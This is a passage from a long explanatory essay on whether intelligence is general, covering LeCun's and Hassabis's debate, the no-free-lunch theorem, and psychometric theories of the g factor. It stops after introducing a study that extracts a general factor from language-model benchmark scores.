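2. Two fibres have four possible patterns: both off, both on, or either one on alone. Each extra fibre doubles the number, so a million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns. Written out, that number has 301,030 digits.
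3. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, gives an answer for every pattern. With two fibres there are four patterns and two possible answers for each, which makes 2^4, or 16, different tasks. With a million fibres there are 2^(2^1,000,000).
4. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all.
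5. That many bits can take at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different values. If each value gives the brain one way of answering, people can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of the tasks.

Comparing the exponents is enough to compare the two totals. The brain's exponent has 16 digits, and the exponent for the possible tasks has 301,030 digits. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

The estimates could be badly wrong without affecting the result. If a synapse needed a million times as many bits, the brain's exponent would have 22 digits instead of 16. Real nerve fibres carry more than an on-or-off signal, which only increases the number of possible tasks.

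However, by the same count, no finite device is general. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, applied the count to artificial neural networks. Describing a typical yes-or-no task with n on-or-off inputs takes at least 2^n bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once n is above 260. A 17-by-17-pixel black-and-white picture has 289 pixels, so a computer that stored one bit in every atom in the universe could not hold the description of even one typical task for pictures of that size. LeCun might accept this, since he doesn't think anything is general, but a standard that nothing could meet doesn't help decide whether people are more specialised than some other learner.

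### What the excluded tasks are like

Almost all the tasks that LeCun's count excludes are patternless. Computer scientists measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million answers that alternate between yes and no. A list of a million answers chosen by tossing a coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list, because there are far fewer short programs than long lists. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula which implies that at most about one list in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than the list.

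With a million fibres, nearly every possible task is a table of 2^1,000,000 answers that follow no rule. Nobody could write such a task down, set it in an exam or have a use for it, so being unable to do it is an odd thing to count as a blind spot.

The tasks that do have a rule are a better test, but we can learn very little about them from the count. LeCun's description of the brain is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits long, and there are about 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) programs of that length or shorter, give or take a factor of two. That is also LeCun's upper limit for the brain. The arithmetic is therefore consistent with people being able to do nearly all the tasks with a rule that short, or hardly any of them.

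LeCun could answer that tasks look patternless to people only because people can't see the pattern. In the interview he compared this to heat. Physicists can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas but not the movement of every molecule, and he thought those movements might have a strong structure that people are "not wired to perceive". But whether a task has a pattern, as defined here, depends on programs, not on what people can perceive. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that the definition does depend on the choice of programming language, but a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, which is negligible beside a table of 2^1,000,000 answers. And if the molecules did follow a hidden rule, people might find it with instruments, as they did with radio waves, which they can't perceive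 either.

In his other example from the interview, which seems to deserve more attention, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, and a few megabytes would be enough to record the new order. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. His reason is that cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, connect mainly to their neighbours, and after the operation signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive far apart. He cites no experiment, but the reason is plausible. If he is right, human vision cannot learn to undo the reordering, even though a fairly short rule describes it.

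That would show that the visual cortex is specialised, but people can solve problems without relying on it to learn the solution. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a researcher with enough recordings from the scrambled fibres could work out which fibres were neighbours by finding those that tend to be active together, then have a computer put the picture back in order.

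### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis and LeCun both accept the no-free-lunch theorem but draw different conclusions from it. David Wolpert proved the first version in the 1990s. It concerns a learner that sees the correct answers to some questions and has to guess the rest. Averaged over every possible assignment of answers to the questions, with each assignment counted equally, all learners are equally accurate on the questions they have to guess. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a stronger version, in which every learner has any given level of error in the same number of situations.

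Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner finds out that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11, and has to guess what 0 becomes. These examples don't restrict what the other 16 numbers become, so 19¹⁶ rules, or about 288 quintillion, still fit. Exactly one nineteenth of those rules turn 0 into any given number in the range. If every rule is equally likely, 0 is no better a guess than 7, though most people would guess 0.

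Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives an example of two scientists who test the same methods on held-back data. One adopts the most accurate method and the other adopts the least accurate. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Nobody would choose methods the second scientist's way, which suggests that nobody believes all problems count equally. Wolpert doesn't either. He uses that assumption as a mathematical tool and writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating it.

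Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no system could be good at everything computable, so any definition of AGI that requires this is unachievable. The theorem shows that no learner can beat the others on every possible problem. But a learner can be general without being the best at everything, and the theorem's result is an average over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn.

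### What follows if the world has structure

Real problems are much more orderly than that average. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks could compress the answers in real datasets far below their original size, which would be almost impossible if the answers were random.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states when the theorem holds for the related task of searching for the best option. It holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when scrambling which option has which value always produces another problem in the set. Suppose someone is looking for the highest point on a map. Scrambling the squares of a map of the Alps doesn't produce another mountain range, so the set of real landscapes fails the condition. On real landscapes nearby points tend to have similar heights, so walking uphill is a sensible method. The paper concludes that the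 sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Physics may explain some of this order. Lin and colleagues note that physical laws often have symmetries and that things mostly affect what is near them, so a fairly small network can capture the patterns that result. A table giving the probability of a cat for every possible one-megapixel greyscale image would need 256^1,000,000 entries, yet networks with only millions of adjustable numbers estimate that probability quite well. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the simplicity of physics is not enough to explain how a network recognises a dog from pixels. The interesting problem, it argues, is how networks find the functions that work, and the same question could be asked about children.

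Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner designed for one domain could be useful in another. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as if they were pictures, and gave them to networks designed for images. The tables had no spatial layout to exploit, but the networks still found patterns in them. This result is only suggestive about brains, which are very different from these networks, but it shows that a learner's range can extend well beyond what its designers intended.

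None of this exempts people from the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert warns that showing the world is orderly doesn't show that a particular learner is suited to it, because the learner's assumptions have to match the kind of order there is. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience can't supply the first assumption, since learning how to learn is itself a learning problem and the theorem applies to it too.

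Some researchers imagine creatures born with random rules for turning numbers into numbers. Each day brings a new number, and only creatures whose rule leaves it unchanged survive. Every creature alive after three days has been right three times, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, unless some rules were more common than others in the original population. The researchers suggest that simple rules were more common in nature from the start, because simple processes produce them more often.

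So people must have built-in leanings, which would mislead them in some possible worlds. LeCun is right about that, and Hassabis concedes it. But a leaning doesn't have to be narrow. A preference for simple explanations is a bias, and it may be equally helpful in repairing a car, diagnosing an illness and working out who took something.

### The argument that people are universal

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a solid basis. Like Turing's human computer, anyone who can reliably follow simple written rules can carry out any program, given enough paper and time. For example, a person couldn't tell at a glance whether an odd number of the million fibres in an optic nerve are active, but could work it out from a written list by starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each active fibre.

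Strictly, the universal machine is the person together with the paper. A brain alone has too little memory to run every program, but so does a laptop without extra storage.

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. He relies partly on a stronger version of Turing's premise, that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including the thinking of a cleverer being. People can already run any program, and they can build machines to supply any speed or memory they lack. Deutsch concludes that no being could understand something that people could not, in principle, understand. He compares the opposite view to belief in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation.

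*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes the first part of this reasoning. It argues that AGI is impossible, and treats the argument that brains are physical and therefore computable as one of the two main objections to that view. But even a reader who accepts that brains are computable can doubt Deutsch's conclusion, because running a program is different from understanding what it does. A clerk could carry out every step of a bridge-design program by hand, and produce a good design, without learning why the bridge stays up. For Deutsch to be right, the clerk must also be able to grasp the explanation. A defender could reply that people can break any explanation into pieces small enough to grasp, and write down the rest. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from universality.

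The claim is also ambiguous. If "explicable" means explicable to people, the claim is true by definition. If it means explicable to any possible mind, the claim is bold, and the record of science can't confirm it, because that record contains only explanations people have found and leaves out any they can't understand. LeCun has the reverse difficulty, because he can't give an example of an explanation that is beyond people without understanding it himself.

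### From running any program to learning any task

Lin and colleagues separate three things about a neural network: what it could compute with the right settings, how large it would have to be, and how quickly it could learn those settings. The same distinctions are useful for thinking about people. Universality concerns only what a person could compute with unlimited time and paper.

Time alone greatly limits what a person can compute. Somebody who followed a program at one step a second, day and night for 80 years, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. An ordinary laptop can do that many simple operations in about a second. So people can in principle run a great many programs that no one could finish in a lifetime. Other tasks have to be done quickly. A person could work out the calculations that a bat's brain performs when it hunts by echo, but not fast enough to catch a moth.

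Following a program is also different from finding one. A cook who can follow any recipe may be unable to work out a recipe by tasting the dish, and learning from examples is more like working out the recipe.

More time would not completely close this gap. Suppose a learner that a computer could run has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. An opponent can work out each prediction in advance and write down the other digit, so the learner is wrong every time. Yet a computer could generate the same sequence by running the learner and reversing each prediction. Turing used a similar trick to build a machine that defeats any given question-answering machine. Ebtekar and colleagues use the result to explain why no practical method can match every computable predictor. They treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs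 more weight, but no computer can run it.

If brains are computable, as Hassabis believes, the result applies to people too. So if "learning" means finding a pattern from examples, Hassabis's statement that a general system could learn anything computable is false when taken literally. This may not matter much in practice, because the obvious program for generating a sequence whose pattern a learner can't find has to contain a copy of that learner, and nobody is likely to come across a sequence designed to defeat their own brain.

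People also learn a great deal by being told. Few children would discover long division from a page of solved examples, but a teacher can give them the procedure in an afternoon. This supports Hassabis's side, because a learner that can take instructions doesn't have to find every program for itself. Instruction helps less with skills such as playing the violin, which take practice even after the learner knows what to do.

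The claim that people can learn anything also depends on whether it is about one adult or humanity as a whole. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite time and memory is strong against the claim that one person could learn everything, since nobody has time to learn every trade. It is much weaker against the claim that a newborn could grow up to learn any one trade.

### Chess as evidence for both sides

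LeCun's favourite example of human limits is chess. "We suck," he said on the podcast, explaining that people can't explore the tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, is good only by comparison with other people, and that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

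Hassabis found it more impressive that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The Decoder also quotes him acknowledging that Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time to choose a move.

Carlsen's losses to computers are evidence of how well people play chess, but generality is mainly about how many different things people can learn. Whether people "can learn chess" depends on the standard, since most children can learn to play a sensible game but no adult can match the best programs. Goldfeder and colleagues say Carlsen is skilled only relative to other people, but their judgment that he is bad at chess is also relative, because it compares him with computers.

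The invention of chess is weaker evidence that human intelligence is general than Hassabis suggests. People invented chess for other people, and it would not have lasted if players could not follow it. A fairer test would use games that nobody had chosen for being playable, perhaps with computer-generated rules, and measure how many of them people could learn to play well.

The programs that beat Carlsen are better evidence for Hassabis. People knew they could not search enough moves themselves, so they built machines that could. But this took many programmers several decades, so it is evidence of what people can do together and with tools, and no single brain had to be that general.

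## The general factor in human test scores

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what a single mind can learn, while psychologists who study general intelligence have mostly asked why some people do better than others. Their main finding, called the positive manifold, is that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. They have argued for more than a century about whether *g*, the general factor that summarises this pattern, also causes it.

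### Spearman's table

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He began with the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, within 100 yards of his house. He tested how finely each child could distinguish tones, weights and shades, and compared the results with how clever the children seemed at school. To measure common sense, he asked two of the oldest children, separately, to rank the others.

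His best-known table comes from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. It covers four school subjects, a test of telling two tones apart by pitch, and a ranking in music:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

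All 15 correlations are positive, and they mostly get smaller towards the bottom and the right of the table. A single common factor would explain this pattern. If the tests have only that factor in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, where a loading is a test's correlation with the factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.63. So one subject's correlations with the other tests should be a fixed multiple of another subject's, and the table comes fairly close. Classics correlates with French, English and music about 1.2 times as strongly as mathematics does, but for pitch the ratio is nearly 1.5.

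Spearman concluded that different kinds of intellectual work correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open what the function was, and the words in brackets make his conclusion compatible with most later theories.

His evidence was thin by modern standards, since the main correlation with pitch came from 22 boys. He also claimed that the common factor in the sensory tests was identical to the common factor in the measures of intelligence. To support this, he corrected the correlation between the two groups of measures for errors of measurement. At the preparatory school, one formula gave 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation, and another gave 0.96. He averaged them to get 1.00. The data suggest a close relation but can't show that it is perfect.

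The positive correlations are among the most replicated findings in psychology, according to Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. There are exceptions among skills that psychologists don't usually test. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, describes a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where most children have parasitic illnesses and treat themselves with herbal medicines. Children who knew more about the remedies did no better on a test of abstract reasoning and worse on a test of English vocabulary. Many families there value healing skills more than school, so a child who spends time on one may have less for the other.

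### How to extract *g* from a table of correlations

Factor analysis is a family of methods that explain many correlated scores by a few underlying dimensions. The simplest relative of these methods, called principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and the four tests together have a total variance of 4.
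2. Choose the weights. Here the four tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes each weight one half.
3. Work out the variance of the weighted sum. Each test contributes its own variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other three, and the result is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.
4. Divide by the total. The first component accounts for 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5% of the variance.

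The three remaining components share the other 1.5 equally. Each test correlates with the first component at about 0.79.

A component like this includes some of what is peculiar to each test. Psychologists who want only what the tests share use a common-factor model instead. In this example, each test has a loading of about 0.71 in that model, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance rather than 62.5%. Real human data are slightly less tidy, with *g* usually accounting for 40 to 60% of the variance. Serpico (2018) gives a figure of about 40% in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*

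These percentages are hard to compare between studies because the first component's share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests and 52.5% for twenty.

Extracting a general factor also isn't a discovery in itself. If each pair of the four tests correlated at only 0.1, the first component would still account for 32.5% of the variance, compared with 25% if they didn't correlate at all. As Schmank and colleagues point out, *g* follows mathematically from the positive correlations, so it can't be evidence for a particular explanation of them.

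### How closely different test batteries agree

Measurements of a well-defined property should be roughly the same whoever picks the tests, and *g* meets this requirement very well. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed the scores of 436 adults on three batteries totalling 42 tests. Most of the adults were twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives. The *g* factors extracted separately from each battery correlated with each other at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries. In *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests*, Floyd (2013) also found strong correlations between the *g* factors from different tests, using five samples of children and adolescents who had taken at least two of six intelligence tests.

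The near-perfect correlations are between factors, which the statistical model estimates free of measurement error. People's actual total scores on two batteries would correlate less strongly. The correlations are also high partly because test designers have similar ideas about what an intelligence test should contain. All three batteries in the 2004 study include a vocabulary test and some arithmetic.

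Kaufman (2012) extracted one *g* from cognitive tests and another from school achievement tests, using samples that included 4,969 people aged about 5 to 19. The two correlated at 0.83 on average, which is high but clearly less than perfect.

The choice of statistical method seems to matter less than the choice of tests. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which *g* scores extracted in several ways from the same data correlated between 0.930 and 0.999. A theorem from 1938 almost guarantees correlations this high. When many scores all correlate positively, any two positively weighted sums of them will rank people in nearly the same order.

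### The hierarchy of abilities

A single factor did not fully explain even the scores of Spearman's schoolboys. Two Latin papers correlated with each other at 0.66 and two French papers at 0.71, but the Latin papers correlated with the French ones at only 0.59. From these correlations, Spearman estimated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair.

Later psychologists therefore added factors between the individual tests and *g*. The most widely used arrangement is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Floyd explains that Carroll's version has three levels, or strata: narrow abilities, broader abilities, and *g*. A researcher first extracts factors from the correlations between test scores. People who score high on one factor tend to score high on the others, so the researcher can extract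 a further factor from the correlations between these factors.

Schmank and colleagues use the model for the Hungarian version of a standard adult intelligence test. Its 15 subtests belong to five broad abilities:

- crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary;
- fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems, such as completing a pattern of shapes;
- visuospatial ability, such as copying a design with coloured blocks;
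- working memory, which is holding information in mind while using it, as in repeating digits backwards;
- processing speed, such as matching symbols against the clock.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the same model when they chose the ten areas in their definition of AGI.

Some broad abilities are closer to *g* than others. In one of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues analysed, loadings on *g* ranged from 0.50 for memory to 0.98 for numerical reasoning. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out a puzzle: fluid reasoning is the broad ability that is often statistically indistinguishable from *g*, but the single tests with the highest loadings tend to be vocabulary and similar tests.

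A vocabulary test can load more heavily on *g* than a pattern test does, even if fluid reasoning loads more heavily on *g* than crystallised intelligence does. This is because a test's loading on *g* is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. If a pattern test loads on fluid reasoning at 0.65 and fluid reasoning loads on *g* at 1.0, the test's loading on *g* is 0.65. If a vocabulary test loads on crystallised intelligence at 0.85 and crystallised intelligence loads on *g* at 0.85, the test's loading on *g* is 0.72. The vocabulary test's higher loading still makes it harder to define *g* simply as the ability to solve new problems, because people can't work out the meaning of a word like "obdurate" by reasoning alone.

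### Getting the same correlations without a general ability

The obvious explanation of the positive manifold is that people differ in a general mental ability that helps with every test. Researchers call this a reflective model, because the scores reflect an underlying cause, much as the readings on several thermometers reflect the temperature. In a formative model, *g* is only an index computed from the scores, just as a stock market index summarises share prices without causing them.

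Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, credit Godfrey Thomson with showing in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a single cause. In Thomson's sampling model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 500, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about half of their elements, or 250. If every element varies equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number in each test, which here is 250/500, or about 0.5.

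Four tests of this kind would therefore produce the table of 0.5s in the earlier example, and the first component would again account for 62.5% of the variance. Yet nobody in the model has a general ability. A person can be strong in one element and weak in another, and someone with a high *g* just has more strong elements.

The model can also produce the regular pattern that impressed Spearman. If one test uses 640 of the elements and another uses 360, they share about 230 and correlate at 0.48. That equals 0.8 × 0.6, the correlation a single factor would produce if the tests had loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on it. A test that uses more elements looks like a purer measure of general intelligence only because it is more complicated.

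#### Process overlap theory

Random sampling is a crude model of the mind. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific one, process overlap theory. In this theory, some mental processes serve only one kind of task, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Others, mainly those that direct attention and keep a goal in mind, serve many kinds. Tests correlate because they share these general processes.

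Test scores can produce a general factor even if no single mental process is used in every test. Suppose that test A uses processes 1 and 2, test B uses 2 and 3, and test C uses 3 and 1. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so if the processes are independent and contribute equally to the scores, each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A researcher would extract a strong general factor from these scores.

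The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In his model they add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway deny this. In their theory, someone who keeps losing track of the question may fail a spatial puzzle however well they can rotate shapes. According to Troche and colleagues, this lack of compensation helps the theory explain why more complex tasks have higher loadings on *g*.

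#### Mutualism

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for example, and a child who reasons better can work out more words from context. The mathematics comes from ecology, where biologists use it to model populations that affect each other's growth. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give two equations:

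dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Kᵢ = cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level in ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it grows. The first part of the top equation describes growth without help from other abilities. This growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit, Kᵢ, and aᵢ sets its pace. The second part adds help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is how much j helps i. In the bottom equation, the limit is a mixture of genetic influences, Gᵢ, and environmental ones, Eᵢ, in proportions set by cᵢ.

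Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt reaches zero. Rearranging the equation at that point gives a much simpler one:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose a person has only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, each with a limit of 10, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.25. Both settle at about 13.3. If the limit for vocabulary were 14, vocabulary would settle at 17.6, and reasoning would rise to 14.4 even though its own limit hadn't changed. So people with high limits for vocabulary will tend to be better at reasoning too.

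This alone can create a positive manifold. Suppose four abilities have limits that are equally variable and unrelated across people, and each ability helps the others grow with a strength of 0.16. When growth stops, the abilities all correlate at about 0.5, which gives the same table again. Van der Maas and colleagues report a general proof that a mutualism model with equal links and a single-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of correlations. A psychologist therefore could not work out from such a table which model produced it, however large the sample.

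### Evidence that might tell the explanations apart

Following people over time provides more information than a single table. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on a reasoning task in which they had to complete a pattern. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. The researchers then compared three accounts of how the scores changed:

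- In the *g* model, a general ability grows and brings both scores up with it, and neither ability affects the other directly.
- In Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge, so better reasoning should lead to larger gains in vocabulary, but vocabulary should not help reasoning.
- In the mutualism model, each ability helps the other.

The mutualism model fitted best. On a common measure of misfit, where 0 is ideal and anything above 0.08 is poor, the *g* model scored 0.107, the investment model 0.099 and the mutualism model 0.000. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. The effects were modest. Starting vocabulary accounted for about 4% of the differences in reasoning gains, and starting reasoning for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains.

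The study distinguishes models with direct links between growing abilities from models without them. Its results count against the simplest version of a causal *g*, but not every version. Kievit and colleagues think a general factor and mutual reinforcement among abilities most likely work together, with growth amplifying early differences. They didn't test the sampling model.

The result has other possible explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a better vocabulary might put a student in harder classes, which then improve the student's reasoning. Measurement error could also produce some of the pattern. Someone with a high vocabulary score and an unluckily low reasoning score will probably do better at reasoning next time, even if vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. This is difficult to rule out with only two tests and two occasions. The participants were also near the end of the period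 when these abilities grow, and their average reasoning score rose only from 29.0 to 29.6.

Process overlap theory has done less well in a direct test. Troche and colleagues analysed data from 228 young adults who took 18 intelligence subtests, two tests of different kinds of attention and a test of how fast they made simple decisions. If the theory is right, each kind of attention should account for a different part of the correlations between the intelligence subtests, but they accounted for much the same part. The researchers note that other general processes might still behave as the theory predicts.

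#### The case for a causal *g*

People who think that *g* is a real cause, such as the psychologist Arthur Jensen, can point to the near-perfect agreement between test batteries. If *g* were an accident of test design, batteries by different designers should have produced different versions of it. They can also point to the outcomes related to it, which Kievit and colleagues say include health, income, education and mortality. Finally, they can cite its high heritability, since Serpico reports estimates that genetic differences account for 50 to 80% of the differences in IQ within the populations studied.

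This evidence shows that *g* is more than a quirk of one test, but it is all consistent with the rival models. In Thomson's model, a test shares as many elements with tests in another battery as with those in its own, so the factors from two batteries would also agree almost perfectly. If *g* is only an index, it could still predict things without causing them, as inflation figures do. In the mutualism model, the limits are partly genetic, so *g* would be heritable even if no gene affected a general ability.

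The objections to the sampling model are a bigger problem for *g*'s critics. Van der Maas and colleagues report three from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although the model implies that such tests should use few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards sometimes correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which would be surprising if every test drew widely on the same elements.

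These are good reasons to reject purely random sampling. They are weaker against process overlap theory, because in that theory damage to a specialised process could leave the general ones intact. Van der Maas and colleagues also doubt whether all the facts behind the objections are well established. Gilles Gignac also objects that *g* seems to be stable from about the age of three, whereas under mutualism we might expect correlations to be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute his premise.

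The main weakness of the causal view is that nobody has found the cause. Spearman later suggested a kind of mental energy. Jensen proposed the frequency of brainwaves, but brain imaging has not supported this. Working memory is the best candidate so far. *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) puts its correlation with fluid reasoning at between 0.6 and 0.8, but with *g* as a whole at only 0.3 to 0.6. The failure to find a cause does not rule out the causal view, because a cause spread throughout the brain might be hard to find. But the present evidence seems to fit a mixture of explanations best: tests overlap, abilities help each other to grow, and some processes, perhaps including working memory, matter to more tasks than others.

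### Why *g* describes differences between people

If a thousand identical people could each practise law, repair engines, play the cello and learn a new language in a month, they would be more versatile than anyone alive, but their test scores would show no *g*. They would all get the same score on any given test, so there would be no differences for *g* to summarise. The correlations between tests would be undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. If luck affected the scores slightly, the correlations would be close to zero.

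The reverse is also possible. Suppose some creatures can do only four simple things, and a poor diet in infancy makes some of them worse at all four. Their scores would have a strong general factor, although the creatures would be very narrow.

So the size of *g* can't settle the argument between LeCun and Hassabis. This limitation comes from the way psychologists study abilities. Jensen (1994) even defines a mental ability partly by what accounts for its variance in a given population. In an example from van der Maas and colleagues, a researcher could know that practice explains why some people play chess better than others and still know almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move.

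Curry also points out that an IQ score measures how somebody did compared with other people of the same age, so it doesn't make sense to say that one person is twice as intelligent as another. Researchers can measure a person's working memory without comparing them with anybody, so they can say that someone who holds eight items in mind has twice the capacity of someone who holds four.

The positive manifold has some bearing on Gopnik's view that abilities interfere with each other. If being good at one kind of thinking usually made a person bad at another, some of the correlations would be negative, and none are on standard tests taken by people of similar ages. But abilities could still compete within each person, just as food and housing compete for each person's money even though richer people tend to spend more on both.

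### Whether *g* is a real kind of thing

Philosophers have mostly asked what *g* would have to be to count as intelligence. In 1974 Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin argued that it isn't a reliable measure of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Curry cites them for the worry that even tests of pure reasoning may partly measure ambition, patience or skill at taking tests. This is a stronger objection to the name "general intelligence" than to the existence of a common cause, because if patience helps on every test, it could be one reason the scores correlate.

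Serpico asks whether intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world whether or not anybody finds it useful. Gold is the standard example, since all gold has the same atomic number, which explains its other properties. Few biological categories have such an essential property. A tiger without stripes, for example, is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism, even if no single property is essential.

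Intelligence might fit this description. Two people with the same low IQ may have different strengths and weaknesses, and for different reasons, such as a genetic condition in one and a head injury in the other. In Serpico's version of the theory, the cluster would include people's performances on subtests and the mental processes behind them, and *g* would be the mechanism that holds the cluster together. He then rejects the theory, because correlations alone can't show that *g* is a mechanism and the other evidence is disputed. If there is no mechanism, IQ scores summarise a collection of separate abilities.

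Serpico compares the search for genes for general intelligence to a search for genes for an animal's "escape velocity from predators". Some animals get away faster than others, and a biologist can measure by how much, but it would be more useful to study the legs, lungs and eyesight that make the difference. This seems right if the aim is to explain how minds work. But *g* may still be useful for other purposes, just as a farmer choosing which sheep to put in an exposed field might care only about their speed.

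Curry gives *g* a more positive role, arguing that it is a good "bridge model" of how the everyday notion of intelligence relates to the mind's machinery. In his view, calling someone intelligent means saying that they are better than most people at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving, so what counts as intelligent varies between cultures. *g* is a poor model of this everyday notion, because it leaves out many of the problems people care about, and a poor model of the machinery, because it leaves out nearly all the detail. But it picks out the parts of everyday intelligence that depend on how well the machinery works, and the features of the machinery that help with problems people value.

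This would explain how *g* can predict success at school and work without being a thing in the head. Employers and teachers reward people whose mental processes help them achieve something others value, rather than rewarding efficient mental processes for their own sake. Curry accepts most of the mutualist explanation of the correlations, so his account doesn't need a causal *g*.

He also expects *g* to predict success better than a very good measure of either mental functioning or any one culture's idea of intelligence, but he offers no data for this bold claim. In Usenge, where a child's knowledge of herbal remedies may matter more than school, a measure of the local idea of intelligence might well predict success better than *g*.

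## The general factor in AI test scores

Spearman's method works on any test-takers, so researchers can also extract a general factor from the benchmark scores of AI models. This factor is usually stronger than the one in human scores, which is some evidence that *g* doesn't come from something peculiar to human minds.

### 591 language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They kept only 591 because many were slight variations of one another. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and history, along with common-sense reasoning. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. Correlations between human tests typically average between 0.45 and 0.50. A general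 factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with the 40 to 50% they give for people.

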